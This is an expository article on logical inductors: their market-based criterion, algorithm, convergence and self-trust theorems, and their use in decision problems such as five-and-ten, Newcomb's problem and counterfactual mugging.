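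Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that S neither proves nor disproves. Suppose S proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever.

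### Why traders must respond continuously to prices

The inductor has to account for each day's trades when it sets that day's prices, but the trades depend on the prices. This circularity can make the inductor lose money at every possible price. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, so the trader buys shares that will pay $1. Otherwise, χ is false, so the trader sells shares that will pay nothing.

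Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between. It can switch from buying to selling within a millionth of a cent but not at a single point, so it responds to prices with only limited precision. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold.

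Continuity guarantees suitable prices for any number of sentences, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem implies that every continuous rule that turns lists of prices between 0 and 1 into lists of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged. The rule used here adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If a price doesn't change, the trader either doesn't trade that sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it can't profit from that sentence in any world.

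### The algorithm

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and then sets prices against it. On day n it takes these steps:

1. List the traders. Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and run each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it hasn't produced a valid trading rule by then, it makes no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list, and the algorithm uses the first n.
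2. Limit their budgets. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. The copy scales down any trade that could bring its losses above b in some plausible world. If the original trader's losses reach b in a plausible world, the copy stops trading.
3. Combine the copies. Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b), and add up the weighted trades. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
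4. Set the prices. Go through all possible lists of fractions until one is found at which the combined trade gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends, because any prices close enough to the fixed point will do.

The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1. If some efficient trader exploited the prices, its losses would have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget would make exactly the same trades and exploit the prices too. That copy has a fixed weight in the combination, and the other copies can lose at most $2, so the combined trader would also make unlimited gains. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

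### One sentence and two traders

Suppose there is only one sentence, φ, and two traders with budgets of $1 each. If the price is p, trader 1 buys 0.8 − p shares each day, so it buys below 80 cents and sells above. Trader 2 buys 0.2 − p shares. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the combined trade is (0.8 − p)/4 + (0.2 − p)/8 shares. This is zero when p is 0.6. At that price, trader 1 buys 0.2 shares and trader 2 sells 0.4, and the two trades cancel because each is 0.05 shares after weighting.

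At this price, trader 1 loses 12 cents a day if φ is false, and trader 2 loses 16 cents a day if φ is true. Suppose the deductive process refutes φ on day 4. Trader 1 has lost 96 cents by the end of day 8. It can spend only its last 4 cents on day 9, so the two trades balance at a price of 40 cents. From day 10 only trader 2 is left, and the price is 20 cents.

If the deductive process proves φ on day 4 instead, trader 2 runs out of money first. The table shows the price in both cases.

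| Day | φ refuted on day 4 | φ proved on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 onwards | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The price gets stuck at 20 or 80 cents because neither trader would push it further. The full list of traders also includes one that buys φ every day after φ is proved, and one that sells φ every day after φ is refuted. These two traders move the price towards $1 or $0.

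### Convergence, coherence and learning ahead of proof

The following theorems hold for every logical inductor whose deductive process gradually reveals the theorems of S, if S is consistent and can describe computations.

Convergence: for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a limit, written P_∞(φ).

If the price didn't converge, it would fall below some p − ε and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 2ε each time. It would never hold more than one share, so its risk would stay limited.

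The limit P_∞ is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability. It is 1 for every sentence that S proves and 0 for every sentence that S refutes. If S proves that φ and ψ aren't both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

The limiting prices are therefore those of a reasoner who knows all logical consequences. A sentence that S neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

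A simple program can be right about every theorem in the limit by assigning each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it finds the proofs. A sequence of sentences is efficient if a program can write out the nth one in time polynomial in n. If every sentence φ_n in an efficient sequence is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

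For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but S can't prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, S can prove the statement about input n from a run of the program, which might take 2^n days. For large enough n, the inductor gives that statement a high price by day n, long before the run ends. If it kept pricing these statements below 1 − ε, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect at least ε and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

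### Belief in consistency up to any computable length

Logical inductors have a property called belief in finitistic consistency: for every computable function f, P_n(Con(f(n))) approaches 1 as n grows, where Con(m) is the statement that no proof of at most m characters derives a contradiction.

The function f can grow arbitrarily fast. If f(n) is 10 to the power 10^n, then for large enough n the inductor assigns, by day n, probability close to 1 to the claim that S has no proof of a contradiction of length f(n) or less. An agent that relied on proofs would need an extremely long proof to reach this conclusion, but the inductor only needs such proofs to exist for a whole sequence of similar sentences. The theorem follows from the previous one because each of these sentences can be proved by exhaustive checking, and a short description of f is enough to write the sentence down.

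The same holds for any other consistent theory, even one stronger than S. If standard set theory is consistent, an inductor given only the theorems of Peano Arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction from set theory within any computable bound on proof length. A program that trusted every theory until it found a contradiction would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program efficiently lists theories that are all inconsistent, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

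The inductor's price for the general sentence "S is consistent", which covers all lengths at once, doesn't approach 1. If S is sound, it neither proves nor refutes this sentence, so the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. One might want a reasoner that has confirmed every instance of a general statement to become certain of it. The inductor's doubt is one consequence of its being computable, since Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approximate beliefs that meet this condition, stay uncertain about unsettled sentences and satisfy even a very weak form of coherence.

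### Beliefs about its own current prices

An inductor is a program, so sentences in S can describe its prices.

Introspection: let φ_n be an efficient sequence of sentences, and let a_n and b_n be bounds that a program can efficiently calculate, possibly as continuous functions of the prices. For any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n that also shrink to zero, such that:

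- If P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, the price of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" on day n is above 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) lies outside the interval from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, the price of that sentence is below ε_n.

The inductor's beliefs about its own prices are accurate except very close to the bound in question. With a margin of 0.01, an inductor that prices φ_n at 0.72 assigns probability near 1 to the statement that this price is above 0.7. If the price is 0.705, the theorem doesn't apply. The probabilistic truth predicate of Christiano and colleagues needs no such margin or error, but no program can compute it.

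The margin also lets the inductor avoid paradox. Let χ_n be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < p", for a fixed fraction p strictly between 0 and 1.

Paradox resistance: P_n(χ_n) approaches p.

Suppose p is 0.8. If the price kept falling to 0.7, χ_n would be true on those days, and the inductor would learn to price such sentences near 1. If it kept rising to 0.9, χ_n would be false on those days, and the inductor would learn to price such sentences near 0. The price therefore has to stay close to 0.8. Whether it is slightly above or below 0.8 depends on digits too fine for traders to exploit. Under any efficient test, the price looks as if it has an 80% chance of being just below 0.8 and a 20% chance of being at or just above it.

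Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks what probability you give to the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

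### Trust in later prices

To state that an inductor trusts its future beliefs, we need a way to express what it expects its later prices to be. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that S defines uniquely, such as the output of a long calculation. The inductor's expectation of X on day n, written E_n(X), is the average of its prices that day for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is 0.6.

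Let f(n) be some day after n, such as n + 1 or 2^n, that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n).

Expected future expectations: for every efficient sequence of such quantities X_n, the difference between E_n(X_n) and E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)") approaches zero.

The inductor's current expectations thus match what it expects its later expectations to be. In particular, its current price for φ_n approaches the average price it expects φ_n to have on day f(n). It may expect the price to change, but it can't predict whether the price will rise or fall on average.

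The self-trust theorem goes further and describes what the inductor believes if its later price is high. It uses a gradual threshold α_n, which is 0 if P_f(n)(φ_n) is at most p_n, is 1 if P_f(n)(φ_n) is at least p_n + δ_n, and rises linearly in between. The sentences φ_n, the small positive margins δ_n and the probabilities p_n must again be efficient to calculate, and p_n may depend continuously on prices.

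Self-trust: let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. In the limit, E_n(1(φ_n) · α_n) is at least p_n · E_n(α_n).

Roughly, conditional on later giving φ_n a probability above p_n, the inductor now gives φ_n a probability of at least p_n. Suppose it currently gives φ_n a probability of 0.3, but assigns a 20% chance to its probability for φ_n being clearly above 0.95 on day f(n). Then it must now assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 to φ_n being true and its later probability being that high.

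The theorem is less informative when a high later price is very unlikely. If the inequality can be off by 0.01 on some day, the conditional probability is still at least 0.90 when the high price has probability 0.2, but the bound is useless when the high price has probability 0.005.

With an exact threshold, the theorem would be false. Let φ_n be the sentence "P_f(n)(φ_n) < 0.5". If the inductor learned that its later price would be at least 0.5, it should conclude that φ_n is false, so it shouldn't defer to that price. With a gradual threshold, it learns only that the price will be about 0.5 or more, and it gives φ_n a probability of roughly 0.5. The inductor can trust its later prices in general while recognizing that they will fail on a paradoxical sentence.

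### The trading strategy behind self-trust

Garrabrant and colleagues first show that the inequality holds for the prices on day f(n). They then use the fact that an inductor learns in time any relation that its later prices will keep satisfying. A single trading strategy combines the two steps. Suppose the inequality failed by more than some fixed ε on infinitely many days. A trader could then use two kinds of shares. Share A pays α_n dollars if φ_n is true and nothing otherwise, and share B pays α_n dollars whether or not φ_n is true.

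1. On a day n when the inequality fails, buy one share of A and sell p_n shares of B. Since A costs less than p_n shares of B by more than ε, the trader takes in more than ε dollars.
2. Wait until day f(n), when the later price of φ_n determines α_n.
3. If α_n is 0, neither A nor B pays anything, and the trader keeps its ε dollars.
4. If α_n is above 0, the share of A is now equivalent to α_n shares of φ_n. The price of φ_n is above p_n, so sell these shares for more than p_n · α_n dollars. This covers what the trader owes on B, and it again keeps at least ε dollars.
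5. After closing the position, wait for the next day when the inequality fails.

The trader doesn't have to determine whether φ_n is true, because it sells its shares back to the inductor later. At worst, φ_n turns out to be false while α_n is 1, and the trader loses less than $1 before it sells. It has only one position open at a time, so it would make unlimited profits at limited risk. The gradual threshold makes α_n a continuous function of the price, so the trader is allowed to use α_n to set how much it sells.

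### What the inductor gains by giving up proof

Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts on proofs in S from adopting the general rule that whatever S proves is true. The inductor avoids this obstacle because its trust in its future beliefs allows for a margin and an error. It can assign a self-referring sentence a probability close to the threshold, whereas in S such a sentence, combined with the general rule, would make every statement provable.

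This lets the inductor trust a later self with far more computing power, since the day f(n) can be 2^n or later. The inductor doesn't need the long consistency proof or extra axiom that a proof-based builder would, and it doesn't have to predict what its later self will conclude.

Another advantage, Levine points out, is that an inductor gives a degree of confidence before any proof is available, whereas a bounded proof search gives only a yes-or-no answer. If FairBot_k finds no proof that an unfamiliar program cooperates, it defects, however likely cooperation is. An inductor might assign "the opponent cooperates" a probability of 0.9 for one program and 0.1 for another.

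High probability is a weaker assurance than proof, though, especially over many decisions. If S is sound, every action it proves safe is safe. But if 100 actions each have an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 0.6%. The theorem also applies only to the same inductor at a later time, so it doesn't justify trusting a successor with a different design.

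### Running time and convergence

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state its running time, which depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions. Suppose the day's trades involve 100 sentences and the search tries only whole-cent prices from $0 to $1. That gives 101^100 possible lists of prices, or about 10^200. For each list, the algorithm may have to check the combined trader's profit under 2^100 combinations of truth values.

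An inductor that had to withstand only linear-time traders could run faster but would learn fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small collection of simple traders in a limited field and using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They leave open whether this would work well in practice.

There is also no general way to tell when the prices have become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence φ and error ε, a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether S proves φ by running two searches side by side:

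1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, S proves φ.
2. For every ε of the form 1/b, look for a day after the calculated one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If one turns up, S doesn't prove φ.

If S doesn't prove φ, the limiting price of φ is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches therefore always ends, which would let a program decide whether S proves any given sentence. No program can do this, so no computable rate covers all sentences. A particular sequence of sentences might still have one, but the theorems don't provide it.

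The theorems also guarantee nothing about any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days doesn't stop it from being a logical inductor, so one could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first trillion days, and it would still meet the criterion. It can therefore be wrong about any finite set of questions for as long as anyone will need the answers. The actual algorithm may do better than the criterion requires.

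The algorithm can't prioritize a chosen question either, so someone who wants to know about one conjecture has to wait while it prices everything else. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the inductor's method of updating its beliefs is "not very transparent". The updates emerge from the trades of many programs rather than from a simple rule, like Bayes' theorem, applied to each new piece of evidence.

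### The limiting prices fail the criterion

An inductor's prices approach P_∞, but a market that used P_∞ from the first day would not be a logical inductor. Logical inductors are computable by definition, and no program can compute P_∞. Such a market would also fail the test against traders.

If S leaves an infinite sequence of statements completely open, there are 2^m possible combinations of truth values for the first m statements, exactly one of which is correct. The limiting prices of these combinations add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 1/2^m. A trader could go through all these combinations in turn, buying $1 worth of one each day and selling it the next. Prices never change, so the trader gets its dollar back every time and never risks more than $1.

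When the trader reaches a description of 20 facts that costs less than one millionth of a dollar, it briefly holds over a million shares. Each share would pay $1 if the description were true, and nothing has ruled that out. The trader's net worth in its best plausible world has no upper limit as m grows, so it exploits the market.

This trader never collects its winnings. Its profit exists only in some possible world, and it sells the shares a day later at the price it paid. The limiting prices would still fail a weaker criterion under which a trader's worth has to grow towards infinity and stay high, because another trader could hold on to its shares. It could buy shares in longer and longer descriptions whose prices fall fast enough, spending half as much each time. Its total spending would stay limited, but if all the descriptions were true, the number of winning shares would grow without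 limit. Another proposal is to count a trader's gains only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability.

Demski finds the result puzzling but doesn't consider it a serious problem. Eisenstat did most of the proof work behind his reply. The two considered a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. Demski reports, from memory and without giving the proof, that any pricing rule that meets this criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion would therefore add only pricing rules tailored to a particular deductive process, and Demski regards such tailoring as foreknowledge rather than learning. He argues that Garrabrant and colleagues should have defined logical inductors as pricing rules that succeed with every deductive process.

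### A market that does not start from a theory

A logical inductor learns to trust that S is consistent but never learns whether to trust the theorems of S, because its deductive process treats them as true from the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, see this as a limitation. They think a good account should explain people's belief in a formal theory by the fact that traders who use it make money. They also object that the inductor makes no use of the "for all" and "there is" structure of sentences, and that the method is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

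Their alternative turns each share into a move in a game. The holder of a share in "there is an x with property F" can exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has property F", for any finite list of numbers the holder chooses. The holder of a share in "every x has property F" must accept an exchange for a share in "all of these numbers have property F", for a finite list the opponent chooses. The exchanges continue until they reach a statement that a calculation or observation will settle, and the share then pays $1 or nothing.

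Under these rules, a share in "S is consistent" is valuable if nobody can find a contradiction. The opponent has to name a finite list of proof lengths, and the share pays $1 if S has no contradiction of those lengths, so it always pays if S is consistent. In a logical inductor over a sound S, the price of this sentence still settles below 1.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show why simpler payouts fail. Settling a complex sentence by checking it over larger and larger ranges of numbers can give the wrong answer. For example, "there is a number at least as large as every number" is true in every finite range but false overall. They prove that no computable payout can approach the right value for every sentence with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all". In their market, the price of such a sentence reflects whether traders can find winning moves, so a true sentence can have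 a low price if no efficient program can find the moves to defend it.

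## Decisions made with a logical inductor

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about what an agent will do and what payoff will follow. An agent can use these probabilities to estimate the payoff of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate, even when it can't prove anything about the result.

### The simplest agent

Let A_n be the agent's action on day n and U_n its payoff. For each available action a, the agent calculates E_n(U_n | A_n = a), the inductor's expectation of the payoff conditional on the agent taking a. It then takes the action with the highest value. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the payoff one should expect on learning that one will take them.

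The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Traders can bet on it by combining ordinary shares. Suppose the inductor gives a payoff of 1 a probability of only 0.2 if the agent takes a $10 bill, and a trader thinks this is too low. The trader buys one share of "the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1" and sells 0.2 shares of "the agent takes the $10". The purchase costs exactly what the sale brings in, and there are three possible results:

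- If the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1, the trader gains 80 cents.
- If the agent takes the $10 and the payoff isn't 1, the trader loses 20 cents.
- If the agent doesn't take the $10, neither share pays anything, so the bet is in effect cancelled.

### How the agent can take the $5 forever

In 2017 Garrabrant described a five-and-ten problem for this agent. Taking the $5 yields a payoff of 0.5 and taking the $10 yields 1. The agent takes the $5 if its conditional expectation is higher for the $5, and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 every day:

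1. One trader starts with most of the money. It bets that taking the $5 yields 0.5 and that taking the $10 yields about 0. The other traders can't afford to move these expectations much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. By the next day, the deductive process has revealed the agent's action and payoff. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and its bets about the $10 are cancelled.
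4. The trader still has all its money, so it makes the same bets again.

If the deductive process takes longer to reveal the result, the trader can do this on a more widely spaced sequence of days.

A rival trader who bets that taking the $10 yields 1 is right but earns nothing, because those bets are cancelled too. The inductor can therefore keep its mistaken expectation forever without any trader exploiting it.

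This is surprising because S has a short proof that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 1, and an inductor learns to price such theorems near $1. But a price near $1 isn't enough, as these invented prices show:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 | 0.0010 |
| The agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1 | 0.0001 |
| The agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 0 | 0.0009 |
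| If the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 1 | 0.9991 |

The conditional expectation for the $10 is 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.1, so the agent takes the $5. An error of less than 0.001 in the theorem's price makes the conditional expectation wrong by 0.9. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a very small probability magnifies tiny errors.

Garrabrant's example is a worst case, and an inductor need not have such a wealthy trader. But it is hard to predict how trading will go, so researchers often study inductors by asking what a hostile trader could do.

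### Eisenstat's reply

Eisenstat replied that ideas from provability logic solve this particular problem. One can modify the inductor so that its prices always satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and every sentence already proved has a price of exactly $1. In the table, the price of "the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 0" would then be zero. As long as the price of "the agent takes the $10" is above zero, the conditional expectation is exactly 1, and the agent takes the $10.

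Eisenstat regarded the example mainly as an illustration, though. The purpose of using an inductor is to handle decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. The agent has no experience of actions it never takes, and Eisenstat thought that solving this problem would require new ideas.

A commenter suggested giving money to traders who bet on each of the agent's possible actions, so that the inductor never considers any of them too unlikely. But the wealthy trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, so it isn't enough for the inductor to expect that the agent might.

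### Forced exploration

The usual fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below some small ε, and otherwise compares conditional expectations as before. This resembles Nesov's rule, in which the agent takes any action that S proves it won't take.

Another version uses a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below ε". As with other paradoxical sentences, the inductor's price for it approaches ε, and no efficient trader can do much better than the price at predicting the days on which it will be true. The agent explores on those days, so its exploration looks random even though the agent is deterministic.

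Exploration sometimes makes the agent take the $10. Each time it does, the wealthy trader's bet that this yields nothing is settled, and the trader loses money to other traders. The expectation for the $10 then rises until the agent prefers it. In the long run, the agent takes the $5 on at most a fraction ε of days. If ε is 0.01, its average payoff is at least 0.995.

The agent has to keep exploring, which is dangerous if one mistake is irreversible. If it takes a disastrous action with probability 1% at each decision, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 decisions. Nesov's rule avoids this risk, because an agent that reasons in a sound S never has to apply it.

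In a discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one participant calls exploration "a hack" and argues that an agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will decide should be enough. Another asks why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits rely on exploration. In these problems, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The reply is that information from early rounds helps the gambler later, so exploring can be worthwhile.

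### When others predict the agent

Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson if its payoff depends on a prediction. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus, which (with the amounts rescaled) is $100 times the inductor's price for "the agent takes the $5". With ε at 0.01, the two possible habits pay as follows:

| Habit | Usual bill | Bonus | Total |
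|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 except when exploring | $5 | $99 | $104 |
| Take the $10 except when exploring | $10 | $1 | $11 |

The agent learns the second habit. The bonus depends on that day's price, which the agent can look up before it acts. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same on those days as on others. In the agent's experience, taking the $10 therefore always pays $5 more, and the agent never finds out that a different habit would raise the bonus.

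The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Suppose the agent starts by cooperating. Its exploratory defections do better than cooperating because the opponent doesn't predict them, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection and defects too.

A predictor that knows more than the agent can cause a different problem. In one form of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the second box is full before it chooses, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would then take that box alone. If the agent kept seeing a full box, it would become almost certain that it takes only that box when it is full, and the exploration rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this, so after a limited number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

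The Troll Bridge problem also has a version for logical inductors, in which the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses in order to explore. In *Musings on Exploration*, the payoff is 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely and 0 for an explosion. An agent that starts out pessimistic about the bridge crosses only when it explores, so the bridge blows up every time it crosses, which confirms its pessimism.

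### Causal and evidential versions

An agent can approximate causal decision theory with a logical inductor by conditioning on taking an action while exploring, rather than only on taking the action. Exploration should remove any correlation between the action and its surroundings, as randomization does in a trial.

In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal agents that use logical inductors make the same choice, which depends on how much the predictor knows. In the usual textbook account, evidential agents take one box and causal agents take both. Suppose a full second box is worth 10, and taking both boxes is worth 1 more than taking the second box alone.

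- If the predictor uses the agent's own inductor and fills the box with probability equal to the price of "the agent takes one box", the agent knows that price. At a price of 0.5, it expects 5 from taking one box and 6 from taking both. Taking both is better by 1 at every price, so both versions learn to take both boxes.
- If the predictor always knows the action exactly, taking one box yields 10 and taking both yields 1. Both versions learn to take one box.

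In the simplest case, each action has the same payoff every day and no two actions have equal payoffs. Both versions then provably learn to take the best action, except when exploring.

More generally, the two versions have the same expectations in the limit if an action's average payoff is the same when the agent explores as when it chooses the action deliberately. They may still behave differently. A problem can have several stable patterns of behavior, and the agents might settle on different ones or never settle. An open conjecture is that, with a suitable choice of inductor, both versions can settle on the same patterns in problems where the payoff depends only on the action taken and, continuously, on the inductor's probabilities for the agent's actions.

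The two versions can agree and both choose badly. Suppose a disaster that costs 2 happens with probability 1%. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's choice sends a letter demanding 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. When the agent explores after receiving a letter, there is never a disaster if it pays and always one if it refuses, so both versions learn to pay. But paying has no effect on how often disasters happen. An agent that pays loses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 on average, whereas one that refuses loses only 0.02.

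The agent can also escape the blackmail because it is too confident that it will pay. Suppose disasters are much rarer than exploration, and the agent refuses whenever this confidence gets too high. If it paid regularly, nearly every letter would come on a day when it was going to pay, so it would become too confident and refuse. It therefore pays very rarely.

### Committing before the calculation is done

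Garrabrant's second obstacle arises when an agent would have benefited from committing to an action before it learned the result of a calculation. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) gives an example with a digit of π. A reliable predictor tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 for an even digit.

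Before calculating the digit, you would assign equal probability to odd and even. A commitment to pay would be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for refusing. Once you know that the digit is even, paying only loses you $100. An agent that uses an inductor's latest prices already knows the digit when it has to choose, so it refuses.

One commenter objected that there may be no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true. The answer might depend on how the predictor changes the agent's code to imagine this. But a similar problem avoids false mathematics altogether:

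1. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether a certain digit is odd or even. The predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd.
2. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay $1.

An agent that reliably pays can expect 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 in advance. One that reliably refuses gets nothing.

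Updateless decision theory handles uncertainty about a coin toss by having the agent choose a plan for both results in advance and stick to it. When the uncertainty is about a calculation, the later agent knows mathematics that the earlier one couldn't work out, so the earlier agent can't write down a list of responses. It has to hand control to a more powerful program whose reasoning it can't follow. It also lacks a fixed prior to plan with, because an inductor doesn't get its later prices by Bayesian updating of its first ones.

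*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tries to supply such a prior with inductors that start without assuming any particular theory. The attempt confuses uncertainty about axioms with uncertainty about calculations, but an agent can be undecided about which axioms are true and still know the result of a calculation.

### Choosing a policy with earlier prices

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a partial fix. The agent uses the inductor's prices from a much earlier day to choose a policy, which is a program that turns today's prices into an action. If the digit of π was still too hard to calculate on the earlier day, the agent chooses a policy of paying. The method also solves the five-and-ten problem, with some exploration. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent takes one box if the predictor can work out which policy it chose.

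It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose, because the inductor's prices may be wildly wrong if the agent chooses too early, and the agent may already know the digit if it chooses too late. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to pick the day. Choosing earlier also doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because as the inductor runs for longer, even its early prices eventually reflect an argument from Löb's theorem against crossing.

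Demski thinks such agents might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a probability slightly higher than the probability they assign to their opponent cooperating. Two agents with this policy would push each other towards full cooperation, much like two copies of ε-grounded FairBot. But this isn't an equilibrium, since each could gain by cooperating slightly less often.

In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that agents that commit early probably do worse on average in complex environments. They can get stuck with bad initial beliefs, and they may fail to coordinate with each other.

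### Hypotheses that promise rewards

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking what an untaken action would have yielded. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision.

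A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward from these tests minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

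These conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test yields that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is 1 in every round. Since it can't overestimate on average, it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An inductor can ignore a true claim about an action the agent never takes, but this agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis without evidence from real tests.

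Agents of this kind can be built with an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always afford another test eventually, but the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero.

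If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only that much time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The limit alone isn't enough, because some hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

The agent may still learn very slowly. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(t·i²) in round t. Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, and only hypothesis 100 recommends the $10. Hypothesis 100 must accumulate more than 0.5 in allowance to win the auction, which takes about 10^2,171 rounds. An allowance of 1/(√t·i²) also meets the conditions and reduces this to about 6 million rounds, but the agent then tests bad hypotheses more often.

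### What these agents learn

If some option always yields at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and a program can efficiently identify both the option and the reward, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor.

The theorem also covers a choice that a logically omniscient agent can't make consistently. The first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it would choose would always want to choose the other option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because the second pays 0 whenever the agent tries it.

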